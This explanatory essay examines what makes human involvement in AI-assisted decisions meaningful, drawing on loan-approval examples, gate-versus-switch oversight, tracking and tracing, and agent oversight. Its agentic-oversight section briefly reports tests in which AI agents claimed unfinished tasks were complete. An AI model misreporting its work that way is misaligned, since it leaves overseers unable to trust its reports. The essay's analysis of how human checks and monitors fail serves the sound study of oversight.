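# Meaningful Human Contribution to Decisions Made with AI

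## What counts as contributing to a decision, and why presence is not enough

Lenders, hospitals, welfare agencies and armies now make some decisions with an AI system and a person together. The system scores a case, recommends an answer or acts, and the person reviews, approves or can step in. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty government policies that require human involvement in algorithmic decisions, but adds that policymakers rarely spell out what they want the person to do. A person can therefore formally satisfy such a rule while adding nothing to the decision. As a working definition, a *meaningful contribution* is a human part in a decision that makes a real difference to it, for reasons the human understands and could act on differently.

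### Three loan officers

A hypothetical bank receives 1,000 loan applications, and an AI system that predicts defaults flags 200 of them. A loan officer then grants or refuses each application, and no applicant gets an answer until the officer has signed. Three officers at three branches each work through a set of applications like this, with the same job title, screen and power to disagree with the flag.

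Suppose three loan officers each decide 1,000 applications, of which an AI system has flagged 200 for refusal. The first officer always follows the system, refusing the 200 flagged applications and granting the other 800. The second tosses a coin for every file, and so grants about 100 of the flagged applications and refuses about 400 of the others. The third weighs each file. This officer grants 40 of the flagged applications, for instance where the warning reflects a period of unemployment and the applicant now has a permanent job, and refuses 20 that were not flagged. The override rate, meaning the share of cases in which the person decides against the system's output, is zero for the first officer, about 50% for the second and 6% for the third.

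In one sense all the officers contributed, because there is no decision without a signature. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a person in that position a human in the loop, and they count a mandatory sign-off as a gate in the process "however routine". Yet the bank could replace the follower with a line of code that copies the flag, and every applicant would get the same answer. Replacing the coin-tosser with that code would change about 500 answers, but a random number generator could do the coin-tosser's job, since the result doesn't depend on anything about the applicant. The third branch is the only one where an explanation of who got a loan has to mention what the officer thought.

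The working definition does not require a contribution to be good. The officer who weighs the file would still be contributing, though harmfully, if they had misread all 40 employment contracts or refused the 20 out of a dislike for certain postcodes.

Scholars disagree about whether someone like the follower belongs "in the loop". Crootof and her co-authors include people who merely rubber-stamp, because they want to study the law as it stands, which regularly puts people in that position. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, reserve the term for people with some meaningful influence over particular cases. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) is similarly strict about the word "oversight" and says that a gate people pass as a matter of routine does not provide it.

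The difference between presence and contribution matters because the phrase "human in the loop" reassures people. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase to greenwashing, since vendors and officials use it to imply safety without showing that the human has any effect. The paper suggests asking whether the phrase refers to training the system or to making decisions with it and, if it refers to decisions, what effect the human is supposed to have and whether anyone has produced evidence of it. The bank could describe all three branches as having a human in the loop, and an applicant would not learn from this which officer had the file.

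### Decisions, recommendations and responsibility

The *decision* in the example is the answer the applicant receives. The *outcome* is what follows from it, such as a repaid loan, a default, or a business that never opens. An officer determines the decision but only influences the outcome, which also depends on wages, illness and interest rates. An officer can therefore change many decisions without changing the bank's losses.

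The default warning is a *recommendation*, which has no effect on the applicant until the officer does something. If the bank let the system send out refusals by itself and gave the officer an hour to stop them, the same score would trigger an *action*. The officer would then be a human on the loop, a person who can stop or change a process that otherwise runs without them. You can't tell from the software's label which of the two it produces. Where officers follow every flag, a recommendation works much like an action, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, as Baum and Laux point out.

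*Rubber-stamping* means routinely approving a system's output without judging it. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and says its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Other causes have little to do with trust in the system. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) mentions a lack of time, context or skills, and the wish to reduce one's own responsibility by following the computer's advice. The cause matters because a course on the limits of AI will not help an officer who has only ninety seconds per file.

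Responsibility is the most ambiguous of these words. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sorts its meanings using a scheme from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. *Role responsibility* covers the tasks and duties that come with a job. *Causal responsibility* means being a cause of what happened, though not necessarily the main cause. Under the paper's test, a person's act is a cause if it was a necessary element in some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. *Moral responsibility* requires causal responsibility, and also that the person could practically have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Legal liability is a further sense, with its own conditions.

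All three officers have the same role responsibility. By the test of Porter and colleagues, all three are also causes of the decisions they sign, since the bank requires their signature. The test establishes whether someone was a cause, but not how much of the result came from them. The follower's moral responsibility depends on whether they could have read the files. If they had the time and the power to do so and chose not to, an applicant who was wrongly refused has good reason to blame them for contributing nothing. If the bank allowed ninety seconds per file, the officer could hardly have chosen otherwise, and most of the blame belongs to whoever set the pace. So a person can deserve blame without having contributed in the sense of the working definition, and a job description is poor evidence of either.

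### What the person is there for

Whether a contribution is enough depends on what someone wanted from it. Crootof and her co-authors distinguish nine roles a human in the loop may play. They offer the list as illustrative, and one person often fills several roles at once.

| Role | What the person is there to do | In the loan office |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, fit the result to the circumstances, counter bias | Grant a flagged loan because the applicant has a new job |
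| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Halt refusals on a day when every file carries a flag |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Explain a refusal to the applicant |
| Dignitary | Treat the applicant as a person and not as data | Hear the applicant's own account |
| Accountability | Bear liability or blame | Sign the letter and answer the complaint |
| Stand-in | Be proof that somebody has done something about the risks | Give an inspector a name on a form |
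| Friction | Slow the process down | Keep 200 refusals from going out in a second |
| Warm body | Keep a human in a job | Stay on the payroll |
| Interface | Connect the system with its users | Type in the details and read out the answer |

People who argue publicly for human involvement mostly cite four purposes: reducing errors, having someone who can answer for the result, respecting the applicant's interest in being judged by a person, and giving the decision legitimacy.

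The most obvious reason to involve a human is to reduce errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that accused benefit claimants of fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involved. A later audit put its error rate at 93%, as Crootof and colleagues recount. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% of the accusations were still wrong. The reviewers may not account for the whole difference, since the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Even if they do, their involvement did not make the accusations reliable.

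It makes sense for a person to answer for a result when they had the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without these, the person is what other writers have called a "liability sponge" or a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame, protecting the system and the people who built it. Porter and colleagues give the example of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but she alone bore criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures.

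The interest in being judged by a person comes in two versions. The strong version holds that a human presence in itself makes a decision more humane, even if the person merely follows the AI. The weaker version, which Crootof and her co-authors find easier to accept, ties dignity to something the person does, such as listening to context or letting the applicant contest the result. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) goes further and focuses on whether the person being judged keeps any room to understand, question and reshape the decision. An applicant may have no such room even when an officer reads every file carefully.

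Legitimacy is the easiest purpose to fake because it depends partly on how a process looks from outside. Crootof and her co-authors cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although where the data came from mattered far more to them than who or what decided. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe a clerk at a motor vehicle office who delivers a refusal and sympathises but has no authority to change anything. They call this "skeuomorphic humanity", after the design practice of keeping features that no longer have a function, such as the shutter click on a phone camera. It has honest uses, since most people would rather hear a grave diagnosis from a person. But an applicant who mistakes the clerk for a decision-maker will plead with someone who cannot help, and may never learn where to object.

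### Serving one purpose and failing another

Each role requires something different. A person who corrects errors must be able to change the result. One who justifies a decision needs to understand how the system reached it, but doesn't need the power to change it. One who absorbs blame only has to be present. A bank could employ someone who accurately explains every refusal but can't reverse any, which would help justify the decisions without making them more accurate. Or it could give an officer full power to overturn a score that nobody can explain. That officer might catch some bad refusals but would have nothing useful to tell the applicants whose refusals stand.

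Some of these trade-offs are deliberate. Crootof and her co-authors think it is debatable whether dignity justifies a serious loss of accuracy, and probably indefensible to lose accuracy for the sake of a liability sponge. They also warn that professionals who want to keep their jobs tend to say they are needed to catch mistakes, which is sometimes true. When it is not, protecting a doctor's job may lead to more injured patients, and improving the system might have been the right response to the mistakes. They advise lawmakers to name the role they have in mind, or at least to make the organisations that use such systems name it. Unless a bank has decided what its loan officers are for, it cannot tell whether they are fulfilling that role.

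### Where the demand came from

In the early 1990s, the drafters of Europe's first data protection directive feared that a computer's result would look so objective that a human decision-maker would give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. In one of their examples, a bank could grant loans on an automatic score alone, but an applicant with a bad score needed some safeguard, such as having a person study the case before the final answer. The directive's successor, the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and European regulators have said that a "token gesture" of human involvement does not exempt a decision from that rule.

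The term "meaningful human control", which gave the wider debate its vocabulary, came from arms control. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo by the British non-profit Article 36 for diplomats meeting in Geneva, asked what such control over individual attacks would consist of. It observed that a person in the loop does not guarantee meaningful control, and gave the example of someone who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, with no other information. This operator is in the same position as the loan officer who follows the flag. States took more interest in the phrase than in calls for an outright ban, perhaps because it left so much open. Article 36 (2016) later explained that it had always meant the phrase to structure the debate, not settle it.

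### Four questions for any human role

"Meaningful" was therefore introduced as a term for others to define. Philosophers, engineers and regulators have since proposed many conditions for it, most of which address one of four questions.

1. *Does the person make a causal difference?* An answer has to say what would have happened without them, or if they had chosen otherwise. The bank needs the follower's signature on all 1,000 decisions, and the follower's judgment alters none of them.
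2. *Does the outcome follow human reasons?* Philosophers call this condition tracking. The coin-tosser reverses about 500 of the system's answers, and not one reversal responds to anything in a file.
3. *Does the person understand enough?* They need some grasp of the case, of the system and of their own part. Suppose the training data contained hardly any self-employed applicants. An officer who does not know this may read every file with care and still trust the flag exactly where it is weakest.
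4. *Can the person intervene, and will they?* The follower has the power to disagree and never uses it. Another officer may be eager to use it, but work under a manager who demands a written defence of every override and none of any agreement.

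## The human's place in the causal chain

Baum and Laux define the basic positions a human can hold by whether a process needs a person or only allows for one. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to answer 1,000 loan applications, and the loan officer goes home sick. If the bank requires the officer's signature on every letter, the applicants wait. If it sends out the system's answers each evening unless the officer has stopped them, the applicants get an answer anyway.

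### Gates and switches

Under their definition, a person is *in the loop* of a decision process if and only if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is *on the loop* if the process produces a decision when nobody outside it intervenes, but the person could intervene to prevent, change or override that decision or the process itself. They compare a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch. These causal facts, not a job title, determine whether a person holds either position.

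With a gate, the system carries out its suggestion only if the human approves it, whereas with a switch, the system goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion in time. The officer's screen could look identical in both cases, but if the officer doesn't respond, the system carries out the suggestion only with the switch.

The same person can be a gate for one decision and a switch for another. In an example from Baum and Laux, a self-driving car changes lanes only when the driver confirms, but picks its own route unless the driver overrides it. A bank could likewise require an officer's signature for refusals but send approvals automatically unless the officer stops them. Asking whether that bank has a human in the loop makes little sense without specifying which decision.

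### Necessary to the process, or to the outcome

The process cannot produce any outcome without a person who acts as a gate. It can run without a person who acts as a switch, but when that person steps in, that outcome depends on them, because the applicant would otherwise have received a different answer.

The careful officer from the earlier example departs from the system's answer in 60 of 1,000 cases. If every letter needs a signature, this officer is necessary to all 1,000 outcomes, and so are the follower and the coin-tosser. If the bank switches to a veto window covering both grants and refusals, and all three make the same judgments as before, the number falls to 60 for the careful officer, zero for the follower and about 500 for the coin-tosser. Most of the necessity therefore came from the signature rule. The new count isn't a good measure of contribution either, since it puts the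 coin-tosser far ahead of the careful officer.

In the other 940 cases, the careful officer reads the file, agrees with the system and rightly does nothing. Under Baum and Laux's definitions, the officer is not necessary to those outcomes, which would happen anyway, but is still overseeing them. They define a human overseer as someone systematically prepared and positioned to monitor the system consciously and to intervene if necessary, so as to reduce its risks substantially. This definition requires readiness to intervene but sets no minimum number of interventions.

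A watchful officer and a sleeping one therefore leave the same record on a day when the system makes no mistakes. They differ in what they would have done if a file had contained a reason to stop. For the working definition of a meaningful contribution to cover the watchful officer, its "real difference" has to include differences that a person was ready to make.

### Correcting during, after and before

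Baum and Laux distinguish three corrective roles by timing. A *synchronous* overseer watches the system as it runs and can step in at once. An *asynchronous* overseer reviews logs or samples later and changes how the system behaves from then on. An *anticipatory* overseer limits in advance what the system may do. The table applies these roles to the loan office, with mandatory sign-off for comparison.

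| Arrangement | If the officer does nothing | What the officer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory sign-off (gate) | No applicant gets an answer | Each answer before it goes out |
| One-hour veto window (synchronous switch) | The system's answers go out after an hour | Any answer the officer catches in time |
| Weekly review (asynchronous switch) | The system carries on as before | How the system treats later applications |
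| Prior limits (anticipatory switch) | The system runs within the existing limits | The range of answers open to the system |

A bank could also let the weekly reviewer reopen old refusals. That would be a new decision, and it may come too late for an applicant who has already lost the house. Reversing a mistaken approval is even harder once the bank has paid out the money.

Every engineer who designs a system limits what it can do later, so the definition of an anticipatory overseer must exclude ordinary design work. Baum and Laux count someone as an anticipatory overseer only if the system is already in service, the limits concern a specific use of it, and the person can inspect the system's behavior and revise the limits. Under this definition, a threshold that the manufacturer fixed permanently is a design choice rather than oversight.

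Of the three, only the synchronous overseer can become necessary to an individual outcome in their sense, because the others act on the process as a whole. This doesn't make the others less important. Suppose an officer bars the system from refusing anyone with a permanent job merely because of past unemployment. That rule might produce many of the 40 grants that the careful officer made by hand, even though the officer who set it never opens those applicants' files.

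### Judging with the system or through it

A person's position in the chain does not show where their judgment comes from. Baum and Laux call an arrangement *complementary* when the person and the system each form a separate view, and *hybrid* when the system's way of representing the case has become part of the person's thinking. Their test is whether the person could, in principle, have formed the same judgment by independent means. A judge who reads a reoffending score alongside the case file could have, but a surgeon whose headset overlays the AI's classification of tissue could not, because the surgeon would not see the boundaries between tissues without it. The difference is a matter of degree, and both kinds of judgment occur in gates as well as switches.

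One of their examples is a doctor who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care. Over long use, the system has changed the doctor's sense of which patients are in danger. The doctor still overrides some alerts, but with an idea of danger that comes partly from the system.

The same could happen at the bank. One officer assessed loans for ten years before the default warning arrived. Another joined last year and learned what a risky file looks like by seeing which ones the system flagged. If the bank hides the flag, the experienced officer can still form a separate view, but the new one may just reproduce what the system would have flagged, including its blind spots. Even the experienced officer's independence may fade. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that people stay competent to oversee a system by practising work that the AI now does.

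Lost independence weakens a check because the checker tends to miss the same errors that the system makes. The share of cases in which an error gets through is

P(system wrong) × P(officer misses it | system wrong).

Suppose the system gets 100 of the 1,000 applications wrong. An officer who notices 60% of those errors misses 40. One who has learned to assess files the way the system does might notice only 10% and miss 90. Overall accuracy can hide this problem, since an officer who always agrees with the system is right in 900 cases but catches none of the errors.

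Hybrid judgment can still make someone better at the task itself, as the surgeon's headset is meant to do. It becomes a problem when the same person is also supposed to check the system. If a bank cannot avoid giving an officer both roles, Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent reviewer who looks at patterns across many decisions, or showing the officer where their judgment differs from an independent benchmark. They don't expect either measure to remove the tension entirely.

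### The human as an oracle

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) analyses such arrangements using computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can compute. It models an arrangement as an *oracle machine*, a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. The developer writes the program and the human supplies the answers. The model doesn't assume that the answers are good, and in one example the human tosses a coin each morning to settle that day's moral outlook.

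The central idea is the *real query*, a question whose answer affects which outputs the program can go on to produce. The option of halting the program doesn't count. If the screen asks the officer to choose a reason code, and the same letter goes out whichever code they choose, the officer has not answered a real query.

Let *x* be an application and *f* the human's way of answering questions. The model then has three main classes:

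- In *trivial monitoring* there are no real queries. The output is some function *g*(*x*) that stays the same whoever sits at the desk, and the human determines only whether the process finishes. In technical terms, the program computes a total function.
- In *endpoint action* there is exactly one real query, and the answer to it is the output. The result is *f*(*q*(*x*)), where *q*(*x*) is whatever the program shows the human. This is a many-one reduction.
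- In *involved interaction* there are several real queries, possibly with no limit fixed in advance, and an answer can change what the program asks next. The human helps to determine the course of the computation as well as its result. This is a Turing reduction.

A route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or reject is an example of trivial monitoring. If it offers several routes, the driver's choice is an endpoint action. An involved planner might start from the driver's wish to visit a sibling, ask about dates and luggage, and then suggest the train.

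The formula for endpoint action implies that an officer who answers consistently must treat two applications the same if they look the same on the screen. Even the most conscientious officer who sees only a credit score can't distinguish an applicant who has just found a permanent job from one who has just lost one.

The mathematics leaves out human limits. A fixed series of 20 yes-or-no questions is roughly equivalent to a single choice from 2²⁰ options, but nobody could choose from a million options at once. Chiodo and colleagues therefore also list ways that arrangements fail, based partly on ethics consultations with more than 25 AI start-ups. They sort the failures by whether they arise in the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human or outside circumstances such as unreasonable laws. A person who can only stop the process is especially prone to fatigue, automation bias and a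 lack of courage. Endpoint action depends on a single moment, so a confusing screen or a short deadline can ruin it. In involved interaction, biases can build up over many exchanges, and a lively dialogue can hide that the human's answers barely affect the output.

Their account of the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris shows several failures. The alarm system, which did not use AI, alerted the monitoring office to a fire but did not give its exact location. The employee on duty was on his third day and working alone. He sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building, and more than half an hour passed before anyone called the fire brigade. The process relied on human judgment but gave the people involved too little information to exercise it well.

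This classification can describe the same role differently from Baum and Laux's. Suppose an officer can sign the system's answer or leave it unsigned, but cannot write a different one. For Baum and Laux, that officer is a gate because no answer goes out without the signature. For Chiodo and colleagues, the officer is only monitoring trivially because the signature cannot change the answer. The officers in the running example can grant or refuse as they see fit, so they are gates whose task is an endpoint action.

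An arrangement can also lose its human element through use. Chiodo and colleagues describe this happening in the credit-score case that reached the EU's Court of Justice, where banks relied so heavily on an agency's scores that the arrangement "slipped back" into trivial monitoring. A bank that only applies a threshold to the score is in much the same position as the follower. Strictly, though, the question put to the follower is a real query, since a different answer would still produce a different letter. The formal classes describe how much room an arrangement gives a person, but we have to watch the person to learn how they use it, even when they use all of it, as the coin-tosser does with endpoint action.

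Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction where it is feasible. A credit system designed this way might prompt the officer to judge whether a postcode is relevant, or to suggest what could stand in for a missing credit history. An officer would find it harder to answer such questions without thinking. But responsibility also becomes harder to assign, because each answer affects the next question and nobody may be able to work out afterwards which step led to a bad refusal.

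### Can a switch protect better than a gate?

Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate. The main reason to believe them is that human attention is limited. An officer who signs 1,000 files at 90 seconds each needs 25 hours. With a veto window, the officer could spend those 25 hours reviewing 100 selected files for 15 minutes each.

Suppose the system gets 50 of the 1,000 files wrong. The hurried signer catches 10% of the errors, or five. The officer with more time catches 60% of the errors in the files they open. If those files contain 30 of the errors, the officer catches 18, but if they contain only five, the officer catches three. The switch therefore catches more errors only if the selected files contain at least nine of them, so whoever selects the files needs a fair idea of where the system goes wrong.

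There is some evidence from software development that people review requests less carefully once approval becomes routine. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before each action. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure proves little by itself. But in a test by Anthropic, which the software vendor Hyrax describes, human reviewers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

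An automated classifier caught 89% of the same commands. That comparison favours an automated check over a human gate, but it doesn't show how a human switch would have done. A human gate need not be a formality, however. Approving a plan is also a gate, and Hyrax notes that users reject 39% of those Claude Code proposes. They may read plans more carefully because there are fewer of them, or they may have stronger preferences about plans than about single commands.

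There is less evidence for switches. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt the agent more often. These users seem to be moving from gate to switch and staying alert, but the number of interruptions does not show how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented.

There are also good reasons to doubt that people are reliable switches. Lehle and Kaesmayr point to decades of research in which operators became less vigilant when the automation was highly reliable. Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that people using decision-support systems mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so are least likely to follow the AI's advice when they most need it. He proposes that they commit in advance to deferring to the AI. If he is right, an officer who relies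 on instinct to choose which 100 files to open will often choose badly. Choosing some files by a tested rule and others at random would avoid part of the problem.

A gate also prevents action while nobody is there, so this protection doesn't depend on anyone's alertness. It matters most for actions that nobody can undo. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a request for approval after such an action as "notification rather than control". The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 gave its safety driver the first warning 0.2 seconds before impact, as Chiodo and colleagues recount. The driver was nominally a switch, but the warning came too late to be useful. A bank might sensibly use a veto window for refusals that it can quickly reopen, and require a signature before paying out large loans.

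So the claim holds for a human switch who has time, preparation and a good idea of where to look, but not for one who has only a stop button. It also follows that causal necessity is not sufficient for a meaningful contribution, since the rubber-stamping officer is causally necessary.

### When agents act too fast

AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps towards a goal, make both positions harder to maintain. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for a research leader. Its reasons for declining meetings, such as short notice, are each sound, but over a week its refusals fall disproportionately on students who need supervision. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and the pattern only becomes visible after the students have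 missed their meetings.

They propose that the person in charge set out a *normative agenda* before the agent starts. In the bank's case, it might have these parts:

- *Purposes*: lend to people who can repay, and answer them within two days.
- *Authorisation boundaries*: request documents and grant small loans, but never refuse a mortgage.
- *Considerations*: give a past period of unemployment less weight if the applicant now has a permanent job.
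- *Escalation triggers*: hand over to an officer when the data are thin, or when refusals in one district suddenly rise.

The agent then works within the agenda, and the officer inspects the results and revises the agenda. The triggers bring back case-by-case review for the files that seem to need it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends a similar division, in which routine work continues within declared limits and stops at checkpoints, because people review worse when approval requests come too often. Some developers already work this way. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that they set controls before writing a prompt, plan with the agent before it starts, monitor it, and review its work.

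A person in the anticipatory role can influence thousands of actions that they could never review one by one, but they give up knowledge of the individual case. An applicant whose circumstances nobody foresaw has to rely on a trigger going off or wait for the next inspection.

Baum and colleagues identify several ways this can go wrong. The person may write a poor agenda, the system may be unable to implement it, the agent may not comply, or nobody may read the results properly. They cite tests in which agents reported unfinished tasks as complete, so an inspector who relies on the agent's account could miss the failure. They also acknowledge that documented agendas and regular inspections can create an illusion of control. An officer who renews the same limits every quarter without opening the logs is rubber-stamping again, only less often. They conclude that a high-risk agent should not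 be deployed until it can be made to follow an agenda that people can inspect and revise.

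## Tracking and tracing: whether the outcome answers to human reasons

An officer's signature can be necessary for 1,000 decisions even if none of them depends on what the officer thought. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the best-known account of what is missing, a theory of the control that the debate on autonomous weapons had left undefined. They argue that a person may make a substantial and intentional causal contribution and still lack control, for instance because they misjudge what the machine can do. In their theory, a system is under meaningful human control only if its behaviour responds to human reasons (*tracking*) and at least one person understands both the system and their own responsibility for it (*tracing*).

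### Guidance control

Both conditions adapt a theory about people acting without machines. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can be responsible for an action that has ordinary causes in their brain, upbringing and circumstances. *Compatibilists* think people can be, and those writing today base responsibility on a capacity for rational control instead of a special power to escape causes. This view suits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, because a theory that required such a power might imply that people lose responsibility whenever they delegate part of a decision to a machine.

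They build on the version that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998, which holds that a person is responsible for an action only if they have *guidance control* over it. This requires the process that led to the action to be *moderately reasons-responsive*, meaning that a person using it would recognise strong reasons for or against acting, and act on them, in a broad enough range of circumstances. The process must also be *the agent's own*.

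An agoraphobic person who sees someone in the street in need of help may know that they ought to go out and that they would be safe, but stay indoors because of the phobia. They recognise the reason to go out but fail to act on it, so the process by which they decide isn't responsive enough to reasons. The test concerns what that process would do in other circumstances, whether or not the person could bring them about. It identifies a disposition the process actually has, much as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

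The ownership requirement excludes actions that result from brainwashing or subliminal persuasion. A person owns a process if they see, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may judge them for those decisions. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets this requirement, because they know they have chosen a random procedure and can't blame the coin. The coin-tossing loan officer therefore owns the process, even though it doesn't respond to any reasons.

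Fischer and Ravizza were mainly concerned with processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend their theory to processes that include machines. If a bank decides through a scoring model, a screen and an officer, all three are part of the mechanism, and we can ask whether the whole mechanism responds to reasons and whether anybody owns it.

### From knowledge to tracking

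They make responsiveness more precise by borrowing from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who wanted to explain why a true and well-supported belief may still fall short of knowledge. Suppose you are watching a Wimbledon final in which Federer is about to beat Nadal. While you fetch a coffee, rain interrupts play and the BBC shows the previous year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. You come back, see Federer serving for the match, and switch off, convinced that he has won. Play later resumes and Federer does win. Your belief is true and well supported, but you would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

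On Nozick's account, a person S knows a proposition P if these four conditions hold:

1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. If P were false, S would not believe P.
4. If P were true, S would believe P.

Conditions 3 and 4 are *subjunctive conditionals*, statements about what would happen in circumstances that may not exist. The Wimbledon belief fails condition 3. Condition 4 adds to the first two conditions because it also covers situations that differ slightly from the real one and in which P is still true. A thermometer has a similar property, since the mercury would stand higher if the room were warmer.

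A system under meaningful human control must track the relevant facts, so that a weapon would detect children near a target if they were there and wouldn't if they weren't. It must also track people's moral reasons, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires that a decision-making system "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and hardware separate a person from the final effects. A system that works with probabilities can meet their condition if it responds reliably enough for its purpose.

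Their clearest illustration is an image classifier that has learned to tell wolves from huskies. It labels every new photo correctly, but it does so by looking for snow, because most of the wolves in its training photos stood in snow and the huskies did not. For the classifier to track the animals, three statements would have to be true:

- Shown a wolf, it answers "wolf".
- If it were shown a husky, whether in snow or among green plants, it would not answer "wolf".
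- If it were shown a wolf in any of those settings, it would answer "wolf".

The classifier does well on the photos it has been given, but it would label a husky in the snow a wolf. More photos of the same kind would not expose the mistake, since they would have the same backgrounds. Tracking, unlike accuracy, also depends on cases that could have come up but didn't.

### The conditionals in the loan office

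Suppose the bank wants to lend to people who are likely to repay, and its policy gives past unemployment little weight if the applicant now has a permanent job. Its decision process tracks these reasons only if the following statements are true:

- *Circumstances:* If the applicant's circumstances were different enough to change what the policy supports, the decision would change accordingly.
- *Policy:* If the lender changed its policy, for example by treating parental leave as employment, the decisions on the affected files would change accordingly.
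- *Irrelevant details:* If only something irrelevant were different, the decision would stay the same.

Let *D*(*c*, *p*) be the decision the process gives for circumstances *c* under policy *p*, and let *R*(*c*, *p*) be the decision that the relevant reasons support. Tracking requires that *D*(*c*, *p*) = *R*(*c*, *p*), within a tolerable rate of error, both for the 1,000 actual applications and for other values of *c* and *p* that could easily have occurred.

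The conditionals don't determine which factors are irrelevant. Suppose people who apply at three in the morning default more often, and the AI system has learned this. One could say that the hour, like the snow, merely correlates with what the bank cares about. The bank might reply that it cares about repayment and that the hour helps predict it. We have to decide whether it is fair to hold the hour against an applicant before we can know whether the system passes.

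A bank could test the first conditional with pairs of files. It might take 40 flagged files in which the policy supports a loan if the applicant now has a permanent job and a refusal otherwise, and make two versions of each that differ only in whether the applicant has that job. Suppose the AI system ignores new jobs and flags both versions. The officer who always follows the flag would refuse all 80 applications. The coin-tosser would give different answers in about 20 of the 40 pairs, but in about ten of those would refuse the applicant with the job and lend to the one without. The careful officer might decide both files correctly in 36 pairs. So when the facts change, decisions have to change in the right direction.

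Researchers have begun to test AI models in a similar way. *CARE Drive* (2026) presents a framework for checking whether the decisions of driving models respond systematically to explicit human reasons. It uses only inputs and outputs, so it works on models whose internal workings nobody can read. But such a test covers only the reasons the tester thinks to vary, so a tester who never thought of snow would not have discovered that the wolf classifier relied on it.

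### Whose control it is

Suppose the vendor now retrains the AI system to take new jobs into account. The follower would get all 40 pairs right without opening a file. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can accept this result, because they require only that the reasons be human ones, whether those of designers, programmers, legislators, policy-makers or the operator. For instance, a self-driving car should obey the traffic rules set by a public authority, and possibly not one driver's eccentric reading of them. In their view, control doesn't have to come from the person closest to the outcome in space or time. People can also improve tracking without changing the software, for example by giving a separate lane to self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists. Similarly, a bank could use its system only for salaried applicants.

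Tracking is therefore a property of the whole process, and a bank's process could have it even if the officer contributes nothing. To test the officer, the bank has to hold the system's output fixed, for example by showing the same warning on both versions of each file. Any difference in the answers must then come from the person. The follower would give the same answer 40 times out of 40, while the careful officer would still tell most of the pairs apart. The working definition of a meaningful contribution requires this narrower test. Regulators are also stricter than the philosophical account, because they don't count design work as involvement in a decision.

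Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider meaningful human control necessary, but not sufficient, for a system to be morally good. They describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They say this weapon is under meaningful human control because it does what the commander wants for the commander's reasons, and the commander is plainly culpable. Likewise, a bank that instructed its system to refuse members of an ethnic minority could hardly claim to have lost control if the system reliably did so.

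### Tracing and the responsibility gap

Philosophers of responsibility use the idea of tracing to explain why we blame drunk drivers. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but they chose to drink earlier, knowing they would drive, and their responsibility traces back to that choice. Tracing can also lead to someone else, for instance if another person drugged the driver's tea.

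The case of an airline pilot extends this idea to several people and a machine. Modern aircraft have systems that steer them away from collisions. Pilots can override these systems but by default defer to them in split-second emergencies, when there is no time to evaluate what they are doing. Before the flight, pilots must therefore check, or have others check, that the aircraft will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who could have checked but failed to, and who then cannot prevent a collision, may be responsible for it. But pilots also have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed, responsibility may trace back to that person. Designers also have a duty to build systems that users can check without undue difficulty.

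A loan officer is like the careless pilot if they could object to a quota of ninety seconds per file but accept it without asking whether anyone can judge a file that quickly.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state the tracing condition as follows. What the system does must be traceable to "a proper moral understanding" on the part of at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying it. That person must

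- (a) understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world, and
- (b) understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them because of those effects and the role they occupy.

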